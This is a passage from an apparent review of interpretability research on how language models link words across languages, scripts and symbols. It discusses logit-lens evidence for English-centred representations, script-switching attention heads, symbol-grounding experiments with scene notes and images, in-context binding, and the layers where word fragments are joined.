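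This is strong evidence that the model can use the same representation across languages and scripts, at least for simple nouns. It is less precise about where that representation forms, because each patch replaced all the layers above its starting point. A patch from layer 0 could therefore succeed even if the shared representation only formed in later layers. Patching from layer 15 also worked (47%), so vectors from the middle of the network upwards were enough.

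### Is the shared representation English?

The averaged vectors suggest a space that is not tied to any language, but Schut and colleagues argue that models choose most content words in a space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to look for the English equivalent of each word in the intermediate layers. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, English words appeared before "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not before grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

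For 71% of the Mandarin words that Gemma 2 27B wrote, the English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. The figure was 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B. Mandarin is a useful case because the count cannot include words spelled the same in both languages, as a Dutch count could with "water". Aya's lower figure may reflect its training on 23 languages, although Schut and colleagues think model size could also matter.

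The logit lens can return only vocabulary tokens, so in a model trained mostly on English, it would probably show "lake" even for a language-neutral vector.

When Schut and colleagues steered language models, directions built from English sentences changed the topic of French, German, Dutch or Mandarin text more effectively than directions built from sentences in those languages. In a fully language-neutral space, the source language should make little difference. But English could have this advantage without being the language of the space, because a model trained on far more English may produce a cleaner "animal" direction from English sentences than from Dutch ones.

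Another of their experiments fits the sum of concept and language well. They mixed a model's vectors for the same question in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch. The model's accuracy stayed about the same across the mixtures, while the language of its answer changed, with a tendency towards English. A shared space biased towards English would explain both this tendency and the benefit of averaging. It would also fit the earlier finding, from work on the semantic hub hypothesis, that a model trained mainly on Chinese has Chinese-like intermediate layers.

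### Latin letters on the way to another script

In some tasks, models go through an intermediate stage in Latin letters that is not English. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, asked models to transliterate words, which means rewriting their sounds in another script without translating them. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40 of 40. These pieces come from "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters, and they appeared before the Devanagari characters did.

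Gurgurov and colleagues call this latent romanisation. To measure it, they counted a generation step as romanised at a given layer if a matching piece in Latin letters had a probability above 0.1. If a word takes four steps and two of them qualify, its score at that layer is 0.5. They averaged the scores over about 130 words. Romanised pieces appeared in layers before the output for all five target scripts (Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek) and in all five models tested.

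The measurement covered only the last ten layers, where clear Latin pieces were already visible in examples. These layers are roughly the last 30% of Llama-3.1-8B, so the result cannot show where romanisation begins. In the tiger example, Latin pieces appeared across the whole upper half of Llama-2-13B, twice as many layers as were measured. The lens also cannot show whether the model needs the Latin form to produce the Devanagari one.

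The task also does not require the model to represent "kaduva" as meaning tiger. A person who reads both scripts can transliterate an unknown word from its sound, and a model may do something similar. Latent romanisation is therefore evidence of a link between two spellings, which may not involve the concept. The romanised forms were more frequent here than in an earlier study of translation, repetition and filling in missing words, which would be expected if they mainly represent sound.

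### Scripts grow easier to tell apart

In the same models, the representations of one language's two scripts become more distinct towards the output. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged each sentence's token vectors for Hindi and Arabic sentences written in their native scripts and in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two versions fell with depth. The Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside each group, peaked in the later layers. The accuracy of a probe for the script rose from near chance to almost perfect.

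The probe's low score in the early layers is surprising, because the two scripts use different tokens and the embeddings alone should be enough to distinguish them. In the two Aya models the probe was accurate at most depths, which Gurgurov and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The other two measures are better evidence of a late separation, since they agree across all four models tested.

They also steered the output by adding to each layer the difference between that layer's average vectors for the two scripts. At moderate strength, this usually switched the script while keeping the reply on topic. For example, a Hindi question in Devanagari about time management received sensible advice in Hindi written with Latin letters. Because they steered all layers at once, the experiment does not show which layers matter.

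Switching from Latin to the native script worked almost perfectly at lower strengths than the reverse. The same directions worked less consistently on other languages. The direction towards Latin converted most of the other scripts tested, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. The opposite direction produced different scripts for different languages, sometimes changing Polish to Cyrillic, Indonesian to Thai script, and French to Arabic script. It seems to mean roughly "not Latin", with the language or context influencing which script replaces it.

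### Five heads that can switch the script

To find the components involved, Gurgurov and colleagues patched each attention head of Llama-3.1-8B separately. They ran the model on 50 pairs of prompts that differed only in script, and copied one head's output at the last position from one run into the other. They then measured how the patch changed the script margin

m = log Σ_native exp(z_t) − log Σ_Latin exp(z_t)

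where z_t is the score of token t, and the sums run over tokens that begin with native-script or Latin characters. An increase of 2 in m multiplies the odds of a native-script token by about 7, while an increase of 0.3 multiplies them by only about 1.35.

Five of the model's 1,024 heads had large effects when the patch pushed Latin text towards Devanagari. One was in layer 20 of 32 (63%), one in layer 24 (75%), one in layer 26 (81%) and two in layer 30 (94%). In the opposite direction, no head dominated and the effects were much smaller.

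Gurgurov and colleagues then intervened while the model answered 70 new Hindi prompts. The table shows how often the script switched.

| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the five heads' outputs at the first new token | 36% | 4% |
| Replace them at every new token | 100% | 77% |
| Set the ten strongest heads to zero | 0% | 20% |

Patching five random heads or the five weakest heads never switched the script. Patching only the top three was not enough, so the effect depends on several heads acting together. Most answers switched script only when the patch was applied at every token, which suggests that the model keeps selecting the script as it writes instead of choosing it once at the start.

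These heads are sufficient to produce Devanagari but mostly not necessary. With the ten strongest set to zero, the model still answered in Devanagari 80% of the time, so other components must also be able to produce it.

The asymmetry makes sense if Latin is the model's default. To produce Devanagari, the model needs a few heads to add a strong signal that overrides this default. Removing that signal does not add a push towards Latin, but sometimes the default takes over, as in the 20% of cases above. The push towards Latin comes from many components, each with a small effect, so a few heads cannot fully supply it. Patching ten heads instead of five narrowed the gap between the two directions.

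Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script is a privileged substrate in language models. "Default" may be a safer word than "privileged", since Latin script dominates the training text and vocabulary, and a model trained mostly on another script might have a different default. Gurgurov and colleagues cite work on Japanese models whose intermediate layers switch between English and Japanese, depending on the target language.

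The same heads had similar effects in unrelated languages. Gurgurov and colleagues took the ten strongest heads found with Arabic, patched in values from a Russian prompt, and could switch a Russian poem from Latin letters to Cyrillic. The heads seem to pass on which script to use, and the rest of the model provides the word in that script. Because the heads work across languages, they do not contain the spelling of particular Arabic or Hindi words. The exact heads varied between models, and the effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, perhaps because it is spread across more heads.

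### One meaning and two scripts in the same vector

A word's representations in two scripts can share most of their features and still grow further apart in later layers. Suppose the first entry of a vector represents the concept and the second represents the script. In a middle layer, "oko" might be (3, 1) and "око" (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 8/10, or 0.8. In a late layer, they might be (3, 3) and (3, −3), with a cosine similarity of 0. A probe could then easily distinguish the scripts, but a probe that reads only the concept entry would give the same result in both layers, because that entry is still 3 for both spellings.

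It would make sense for the model to add script information late, since it must eventually output either Latin or Cyrillic tokens. This would also fit the sharp drop in feature overlap near the output. In Karne's follow-up, however, topic features such as "mice" failed to activate on Cyrillic text more often in deeper layers. If only the script part changed, these features would remain equally active in both alphabets, so the result suggests that script and topic are not always fully separate.

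A count of features across languages shows a similar progression. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how often each feature in Llama 3.2 1B was active in 15 languages. They scaled these rates to add up to one and calculated their entropy:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_15 ln p_15)

Scores range from 0 for a feature active in only one language to ln 15, or about 2.7, for a feature equally active in all 15. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Features limited to one language and those shared by two to eight were mostly in the middle to late layers.

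This supports the idea that models move from shared meaning towards a particular language, but it provides little evidence about individual concepts. Andrylie and colleagues searched for language-specific features only among those active on more than a tenth of the tokens in at least one language, which would exclude a feature as rare as one for "tiger".

The same measure helps explain an apparent conflict with the Serbian results. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that text in its native script and a romanised version of it activated almost entirely different language-associated units. Their Jaccard overlap was generally below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap in individual neurons rose to about 0.3 near layer 9 of 16 (56%), while the overlap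 in sparse autoencoder features stayed low throughout.

Verma and colleagues selected units with low entropy, which respond mainly to particular languages. A feature for eyes that is active in every language has high entropy, so the comparison excluded it. Their result shows that models mark the script with separate units, but models could still share many other units across scripts. In the same study, larger models could translate romanised text fairly well even though the overlap remained low.

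Their romanised text also came from an automatic converter, so the models may rarely have seen anything like it, whereas Serbian speakers use both alphabets. Romanisation can also remove information. In one of Gurgurov and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B received a request for a short story in Marathi, an Indian language. The model began a story about a bird in a tree when the request was in Devanagari, but described a dish with five or six ingredients when it was in Latin letters. This is probably because the Marathi word for "story" becomes "gosht", which is also how Hindi speakers write "meat" in Latin letters, although the two words are spelled differently in Devanagari.

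## How does the connection form, and which attention heads carry it?

Llama-3.1-8B has a few attention heads that can switch the script of an answer, but a finished model reveals little about how it learned which written forms belong together. Researchers can study the learning itself by training small models from scratch and saving copies along the way. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, did this with words that each had two unrelated tokens. (Their first author is not the Wu behind the semantic hub hypothesis.)

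The title refers to a problem the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Words are abstract symbols, and other words alone can't give them meaning. Someone who knows no Hungarian can look up any word in a Hungarian dictionary and find only more Hungarian. On Harnad's account, symbols get their meaning from a connection to perception and action in the world. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the reader with the dictionary.

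### Two tokens for every word

Wu and colleagues used CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children that also includes notes on what was happening, such as "runs to toy box" or "dog is barking". They built a tokenizer that gives every word one token for these scene notes and another for speech. "Book" in a note and "book" in an utterance therefore start out as unrelated as "seven" and "7" in an ordinary tokenizer.

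In one training example, a note describes the child taking a book from the mother, and the mother then mentions "a book" aloud. To test the connection, Wu and colleagues gave the model a note that the child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this". They measured the probability the model gave to "book" as the next spoken token. Then they changed "book" to "toy" in the note and measured the probability of "book" again. The test covered 100 common nouns, each in ten contexts that did not appear in training.

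The measure is surprisal, which is high when the model gives a word *w* a low probability in context *c*:

s(w | c) = −log P(w | c)

The grounding information gain for a noun is its average surprisal after notes about the other 99 nouns, minus its surprisal after a note about the noun itself:

G(v) = average over u of s(v in speech | note with u) − s(v in speech | note with v)

Suppose the model gives the spoken "book" a probability of 0.20 after a note about a book, 0.02 after a note about a toy, and 0.05 after a note about a cup. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 1.61, 3.91 and 3.00. The two mismatched notes average 3.45, so the gain is about 1.84, which means the matching note makes "book" about 6.3 times as likely as a typical mismatched one. A gain of zero means that the noun in the note makes no difference on average.

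Most of the 99 mismatches are easy to beat because few of them are closely related to books. A model that had only learned that notes about animals come before talk about animals would still show a positive gain for "horse". Comparing "horse" only with "cow", "sheep" and the other animals on the list would be a stricter test.

### Beyond counting shared appearances

The gain grew during training in Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama, and in Mamba-2, a newer design that uses a compressed running summary of the text instead of attention. In both, the surprisal of the spoken word fell steadily after a matching note but soon levelled off at a high value after a mismatched one. LSTMs, an older kind of network that also keeps a running memory of the text, showed little difference between the two conditions.

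Wu and colleagues then checked whether the models had merely learned which tokens often appear close together. For each noun, they counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both of its tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in gain between nouns was explained by the logarithm of this count. In Transformers and Mamba-2, the explained share rose sharply early in training and then fell, even though the gain kept growing. In the LSTMs, the share kept rising while the gain barely increased.

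So the number of shared appearances does not fully determine how strong the connection becomes. The models could learn only from patterns in this text, but a count over 512 tokens is a crude summary of those patterns, and the result doesn't show what else the models learned from. The share could also fall because frequent nouns reach their limit first and rarer ones catch up.

Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTMs' failure to their memory. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into one running state, and it can't look up an earlier token by its content. This explanation is reasonable, but they trained only four-layer LSTMs, so larger ones might do better. Mamba-2 succeeded, so a model can learn this kind of connection without attention heads. In a Transformer, though, a scene note can affect a later position only through attention.

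### Heads that bring the scene into speech

To find the heads responsible, Wu and colleagues examined a 12-layer Transformer and calculated a saliency score for every attention weight:

I_ℓ = | Σ_h A_h,ℓ ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h,ℓ |

Here A_h,ℓ holds the attention weights of head h in layer ℓ, L is the model's prediction error, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A weight has high saliency if it is large and a small change in it would noticeably change the error. The relevant weights run from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken noun, where the model predicts that noun. Their saliency was low early in training and later peaked in layers 7 to 9 (58 to 75% of the way through the model).

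The tuned lens gave similar results. Even after 20,000 training steps, it could not predict the spoken noun well from the early layers. At step 10,000, surprisal began to drop markedly at layer 7. The tuned lens tends to reveal an answer too early rather than too late, so its poor predictions from the early layers are more informative.

Wu and colleagues identified two kinds of attention head, which they named after earlier work on retrieval. A *gather head* moves information from earlier tokens to the noun in the note. An *aggregate head* moves information from that noun to the position where the model predicts the next word. To qualify as either type, a head had to have at least 30% of its saliency on the relevant route. In one example, the note mentions a painted picture and a horse, and the child then says "my favorite animal is the". Only one head, in layer 7, qualified as an aggregate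 head in this example, and it linked "horse" in the note to the final "the".

Gather heads were in layers 3 to 4 on average (25 to 33% of the model's depth), and aggregate heads were in layers 7 to 8 (58 to 67%). Wu and colleagues then set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table shows surprisal when they removed aggregate heads.

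| Training step | Aggregate heads found per test | Intact model | Random heads removed | Aggregate heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.7 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

At step 20,000, removing fewer than seven chosen heads raised the surprisal of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, while removing random heads left it at 4.76. If surprisal was computed with natural logarithms, the word's typical probability fell from about 0.8% to 0.4%. The model without the chosen heads had higher surprisal than the intact model had at step 10,000.

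Removing the gather heads slightly lowered surprisal, to 4.69. Wu and colleagues think this is because their test sentences contain so little information to gather. For example, if the whole note is that the child asked for a new book, the token "book" already contains the necessary information. Gather heads might matter more for a symbol split into several tokens, such as an emoji.

This is good causal evidence that aggregate heads help the model get from one token to the other. But the table reports the surprisal of the right word, not the grounding information gain, so it does not show how much of the difference between matching and mismatched notes depends on these heads. Some of the increase in surprisal could come from general damage that disabling random heads in the same layers would not cause.

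The experiment also doesn't show where the form changes. An earlier layer might give both tokens for "horse" a common representation, which the aggregate head then copies. Or the head might read a vector specific to the scene token and write one that favours the spoken token. Wu and colleagues did not compare the two tokens' vectors, so their study establishes a causal route between the forms but not a shared representation.

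### Pictures instead of scene notes

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them. DINOv2, an image model trained without text, turned each photograph into vectors that replaced the scene notes. The researchers kept DINOv2 fixed and trained a new 12-layer Transformer on its vectors together with the dialogues. For the mismatched condition, they used an image generator to paint over the relevant object.

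The results resembled those from the transcripts. A matching photograph made the right word less surprising. This effect grew, while its correlation with co-occurrence peaked early and then declined. The effect was somewhat smaller than with text. In a third version, replacing the photographs with captions made the effect larger.

Aggregate heads again appeared at about the same depth, with an average layer between 7.7 and 8.5. Here a head qualified if at least 70% of its saliency from the picture came from the object's own area. After 300,000 steps, removing the roughly 34 heads that qualified raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96. Removing random heads also raised it, to 8.11, partly because so many were removed at once. With a threshold of 90%, about 13 heads qualified, and removing them raised surprisal to 8.40, compared with 7.87 for random heads.

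The heads were less specific early in training. At 20,000 steps, removing the heads that met the 70% threshold did no more harm than removing random heads.

Wu and colleagues also looked at LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model that handles both images and text and so is a better guide to systems in use. They found many heads that seemed to aggregate in the same way, but did not systematically identify them or test what happens without them. LLaVA's image vectors come from CLIP, which learned from captions and so already contains some information about language. LLaVA may also store information about the whole image at positions outside the object, which makes it harder to tell which heads carry the object's identity.

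### Can a scene note stand for the world?

In the transcript experiment, the "world" consists of words that an adult typed. Someone saw the dog, recognised it and wrote "dog", and then the model received a token for it. A person had already done the perceptual work Harnad had in mind before training began, and the model learned to predict one arbitrary token from another.

Wu and colleagues partly accept this. They call the transcripts a proxy for grounding and say that these experiments can also be seen as studies of symbol binding, or how symbols are connected with one another. The link between "seven" and "7" is a matter of binding, since both are written forms, so the transcript experiment is closer to that case than the one with photographs. However, the second token in the transcript experiment stands for a word with the same spelling in a different setting, and real numerals also have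 uses of their own.

The results with photographs are better evidence for grounding in Harnad's sense. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so no one had already named the object for the model. Painting over the object made its name less likely, so the word depended on what was in the picture. Wu and colleagues stress that Harnad requires such a causal link, and that earlier studies often relied on correlations between image and text vectors.

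A causal link from pictures to words may still fall short of what he meant. The model never handles a book or looks for one, and it can't discover by acting that it has used the word wrongly. A simple image classifier's labels also depend causally on images, and few people would say it understands them. Whether the photographs are enough therefore depends on how much perception and action we count as part of grounding, which the experiments can't settle.

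### Labels that hold for one prompt

Some symbols get their meaning from the prompt. In a multiple-choice question, "B" may stand for "tiger", and in the next question for "1945". A made-up label also gets its meaning this way, as in "call the large box a dax". The model can't have learned these pairs in training, so they can't be in the embedding table, and it has to build the connection while reading the prompt.

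Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model could do this by adding the same identifying vector to both members of a pair. In the sequence "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall", the model would add one vector to its representations of "Alice" and "friendly", and another to those of "Bob" and "tall". When "Bob" appears again, the model would find the vector that goes with it and retrieve the attribute with the same vector. An answer letter and its option could be linked in the same way. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Lieberum and colleagues, who found that some heads gather the content of the options and others produce the correct letter.

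Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined a more abstract case in Llama3-70B. Each prompt contained two sequences with the same pattern and a third for the model to complete, for example "fog pen fog", "cup sky cup" and "oak bus". The answer here is "oak", because the third word repeats the first. In other prompts, the third word repeated the second. The words were random, so only their positions and repetitions mattered. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

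Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves this in three steps:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* mark the last "fog" as a repeat of the first word, whatever that word is.
- In intermediate layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the two complete sequences to predict that a repeat of the first word should come next.
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up what the first word was this time, and return "oak".

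To test the early step, the researchers needed to separate a word's role from its identity. "Fog pen fog" and "pen fog fog" both end in "fog", but the last word repeats the first word in one and the second in the other. When they copied the heads' output at the last word from one kind of prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted from "oak" towards "bus". The copied vectors must have contained the word's role, because the word itself was the same in both prompts.

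Disabling any of the three kinds of head quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. In a control experiment with other heads from the same layers, the researchers had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. So the three kinds are necessary, as well as sufficient to shift the answer, at least on the 20 or so prompts per test. The heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular words, so their roles were not completely abstract.

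Roles such as "first word" have no written symbol in this study, so its findings apply to answer letters and invented labels only by analogy. The last step, going from a role to "oak", is the most relevant. It resembles going from the letter "B" to "tiger" because in both cases the model has to look up a value that holds only in the current prompt.

### When a model memorises instead

A model could memorize fixed pairs, but it needs a general method for pairs that change. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested what makes a model learn the general method. They trained 12-layer Transformers from scratch on the same two patterns, with one complete sequence as an example. Three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads. The small models applied the rule by gradually rearranging the vector at the last position,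 without developing the other two kinds of head.

To measure how much a model relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the example's third word for each pattern. They then added the difference between the two averages to that position in a new prompt, in every layer at once. If the model used the roles, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the answer switched this way.

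The flip rate depended strongly on how varied the training data were. It was 0% with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. Models trained on 100 tokens reached 95% when the data had ten patterns instead of two.

In another version, half of the tokens appeared only in the first role during training and half only in the second. The models did almost perfectly on new examples of this kind, but the flip rate fell to nearly zero. They had learned which role belonged to which token. When the researchers swapped the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but models with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

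In ordinary text, "seven" and "7" always go together, so a memorised link is enough, while the letter "B" stands for something different in almost every question. If these results carry over to large models, the two connections may rely on different mechanisms, so evidence about one would be weak evidence about the other. Memorisation may be only a stage, since the models with few tokens eventually switched to abstract roles after much longer training. Li and Webb say they don't know how this works in large models with mixed training data.

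They found similar results for invented pairs such as "Alice friendly". Intervening on the identifying vectors switched the answer in every test when tokens could appear as either names or attributes. The success rate fell to 44% when every token had a fixed role in training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens.

A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks. Unlike the LSTMs, which failed to connect scene notes with speech, this network received all the tokens at once and did not have to remember them. The two results suggest that a model needs some form of access to the earlier tokens, and that attention heads are one way to provide it.

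### From a description to its word

"Earth's natural satellite" and "moon" are two written forms of one concept, although the first is a description rather than a symbol. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 70B example descriptions paired with their words, then a new description to name (*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*). The model found the right word 75% of the time with one example and 88% with 24. The examples have to show what kind of answer to give, but they don't assign a new meaning to "moon".

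From around layers 36 to 40 of 80 (45 to 50%), the vectors at the last position kept much the same arrangement of concepts through the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues isolated the set of directions that later layers share, which they call a conceptual subspace. They then corrupted part of the prompt and copied in only the part of the clean vector that lies in this subspace:

h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

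The matrix P keeps the chosen directions and removes all others. When the researchers corrupted the examples, patching at about layer 40 (50% depth) restored around 90% of the lost performance. When they corrupted the new description instead, recovery peaked at 98% around layer 42 (53% depth) and was still 82% at layer 78. Patching random directions restored much less.

Removing the subspace did the most damage around layers 44 to 45 (55 to 56% of the way through the model) and layers 77 to 78 (96 to 98%), where the right word became less than 40% as likely as before. The model still found some of the right words, so it must have other ways to reach them. When the researchers kept only the subspace, the model did nearly as well as usual in most layers. It did worse only in the last few, probably because those layers were preparing a particular written word.

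The roles of the important heads also changed with depth. Heads that extracted information from the examples were in layers 17 to 40 (21 to 50% of the model's depth). Those that processed the new description were mostly in layers 33 to 42, with a last group in layers 79 and 80 that may turn the concept into a token. The examples therefore affected the computation before the model had identified a concept.

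*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) also describes a concept subspace that emerges with depth, using relations such as country to capital. Patching had almost no effect through layer 14, began to work around layers 15 to 20, and improved steeply after layer 21. But as in the study of expertise, changes nearer the output tend to have larger effects anyway. The patches by Xu and colleagues became less effective near the output, so they indicate more clearly where the model uses the concept.

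### The concept and the form of the answer

A model asked for the opposite of "hot" might have to write "cold", the French "froid", or the letter of the correct multiple-choice option. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) examined whether Llama 3.1 represents the relation "opposite" the same way in each case.

They compared two kinds of vector, each the sum of the outputs of selected attention heads. For a *function vector*, they chose the heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when patched into a prompt with scrambled examples. For a *concept vector*, they chose the three heads whose outputs depended most on the relation and least on the format. They found these three by measuring how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checking how well high similarity matched pairs with the same relation.

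Function vectors for multiple-choice prompts were similar whatever the relation, and seemed to contain more about choosing an option than about a relation such as opposites. Concept vectors captured the relation better. Vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across two languages and 0.7 between open questions and multiple choice. The attention heads they came from were in early to middle layers. Adding a concept vector worked best at layer 14 of 32 in the smaller model (44% of the way through) and layer 31 of 80 in the larger one (39%).

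A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), covered seven relations and four models. The heads that best encoded the relation and those that most affected the answer were in similar layers but hardly overlapped. In each model, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common.

In one example, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended in "salty". Adding a function vector taken from English prompts about opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts began with one. The concept vector from multiple-choice prompts still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

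So a model can carry a relation and the required form of the answer in partly different heads, much as it seems to handle a word and its script separately. But concept vectors steer a model less effectively than function vectors. In the 2025 study, adding a concept vector to a prompt without examples made the larger model give the opposite only 2% of the time, compared with 58% for a function vector. Neither kind of vector helped much there when it came from multiple-choice prompts.

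### No common representation of "next"

Opiełka and colleagues found no concept vector for "previous" and "next". They used pairs from ordered lists, such as "Monday → Tuesday" and "seven → eight", and rows of letters or words in which the model had to name the item before or after an asterisk. No head's outputs grouped the prompts by relation across these tasks. The best head scored 0.16 on their measure, compared with 0.75 for the best head on relations such as opposites.

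Llama 3.1 70B was still right 98% of the time on ordered lists and 62% of the time on the rows with an asterisk, so it may have used separate methods for familiar lists and for positions in a row.

Separate methods could explain why the model had trouble with unfamiliar orders. In another test, it saw an alphabet and an example of "abc" becoming "abd", then had to change a new string in the same way. Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place, and zero with ten or more out of place. With an alphabet of symbols such as "#" and "$", it scored 15%, when guessing would give 10%.

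These tasks might not share a representation. The day after Monday depends on a memorised order, while the letter after an asterisk depends on its position in the prompt. English uses "next" for both, but a model could treat them as different relations and still answer correctly. It might then connect an arrow or "+1" with "next" in one kind of list but not in another.

Opiełka and colleagues also searched only for linear representations, and "next" may not have one. On the digit circle that Levy and Geva found, each digit is a 36° turn from the one before it. The step from 2 to 3 points in the opposite direction from the step from 7 to 8, so no single direction could be added to every digit to get the next one. A model could represent "next" as that turn, and a search for one common direction would miss it.

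## Is the connection confined to particular layers?

Researchers have found parts of the connection between words and symbols at very different depths. In Llama 3 8B, probes trained on numerals worked on numerals from about layer 3 but worked best on number words at layer 14. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the attention heads that can switch the script of an answer are in layers 20 to 30.

The table lists the main results for which a layer depth was reported. "Usable" means that later layers produced the right output from a vector that researchers had copied in. This does not show that the model needs that vector.

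| Written forms | Study | Model | Relative depth | What the study showed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals and number words | Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B | 44% | Readable |
| "3" and "three" in equations | Wu, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3; Llama-2 | 78%; 94% | Steering changes the output |
| Drawn eyes and "eye" | Tarng and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5 | One middle layer | Readable |
| "♥" and "loved" | Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 67% | Readable |
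| Emoji and their descriptions | Li, Meka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | Weak similarity, with no baseline |
| Serbian sentences in two scripts | Karne | Gemma 3 27B | Most of the network, except near the output | Readable |
| One noun in several languages | Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 47% and above | Usable |
| Hindi in Latin letters and Devanagari | Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 63 to 94% | Choice of script computed, but these heads mostly not needed |
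| Scene-note and spoken tokens | Wu, Ma and colleagues | A 12-layer Transformer | 58 to 67% | Partly needed |
| A description and its word | Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1 70B | 50 to 53%; 55 to 56% and 96 to 98% | Usable; partly needed |

No row shows the layer where a model computes the link between "seven" and "7", or a layer it needs for that link. The depths for drawn eyes, the heart and emoji are simply the layers researchers chose to examine.

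The rows also cover different positions in the text. Levy and Geva read the vector at the number word itself, while Xu and colleagues worked at the end of the prompt, where the answer appears. Attention has to carry information from the word to the end of the prompt, so results there will tend to appear in later layers.

### Three stages

A common account is that early layers join tokens into words, middle layers work with meanings that different written forms share, and late layers choose the form to write. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, credit the idea of the early stage to a 2024 paper by Lad and colleagues, which describes early layers as turning word fragments into an internal vocabulary for later layers. The semantic hub hypothesis describes much the same sequence.

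The late stage fits the results well. The heads that can switch scripts are all in the last 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts drops near the output, and "3" pulls ahead of "three" only about 78% of the way through Llama-3.

The evidence for the middle stage is less clear. Many of the depths in the table fall between 44% and 67%, as the account predicts, but the Serbian overlap was high across most of the network. Wu, Yu and colleagues found the clearest match between "5+3" and "five plus three" in the early-middle layers, and the embeddings of a numeral and its word are already similar before the first layer. When each form is a single token, the model has no tokens to combine, so the account doesn't explain why the link would form only once the model reaches the middle layers.

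### Joining fragments into a word

The best causal evidence for the early stage comes from artificially split words. Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and also gave the model each word in two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". The whole word and its two pieces have three unrelated token numbers, so they have no more in common at the input than "seven" and "7" do.

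At layer 30 of 32, they measured what they call canonicity, the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece of a split word and the vector at the whole word. The split word led to the same most likely next token as the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of words with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. "Ad" plus "vanced" led the model to predict continuations that fit "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

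To find the layer that joins the pieces of a word, the researchers patched values between pairs of words that shared one piece. "Po" plus "or" gave a vector close to that of "poor", but "err" plus "or" gave one far from that of "error". Both words end in "or", so any difference at that position must come through attention from the piece before it.

Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at zero) from the successful word into the other closed 53% of the gap between them. Similarity to the successful word rose from about 0.43 to about 0.71, compared with 0.95 in that word's own run. No other single component had as large an effect. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model does not have to build one word from two tokens, copying the same output closed only about 6% of the gap.

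The result was different for pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward block's output closed 53%. So attention seems to bring over some information about the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the second. Setting that block's output to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, so the block contributes, but the model doesn't depend on it entirely.

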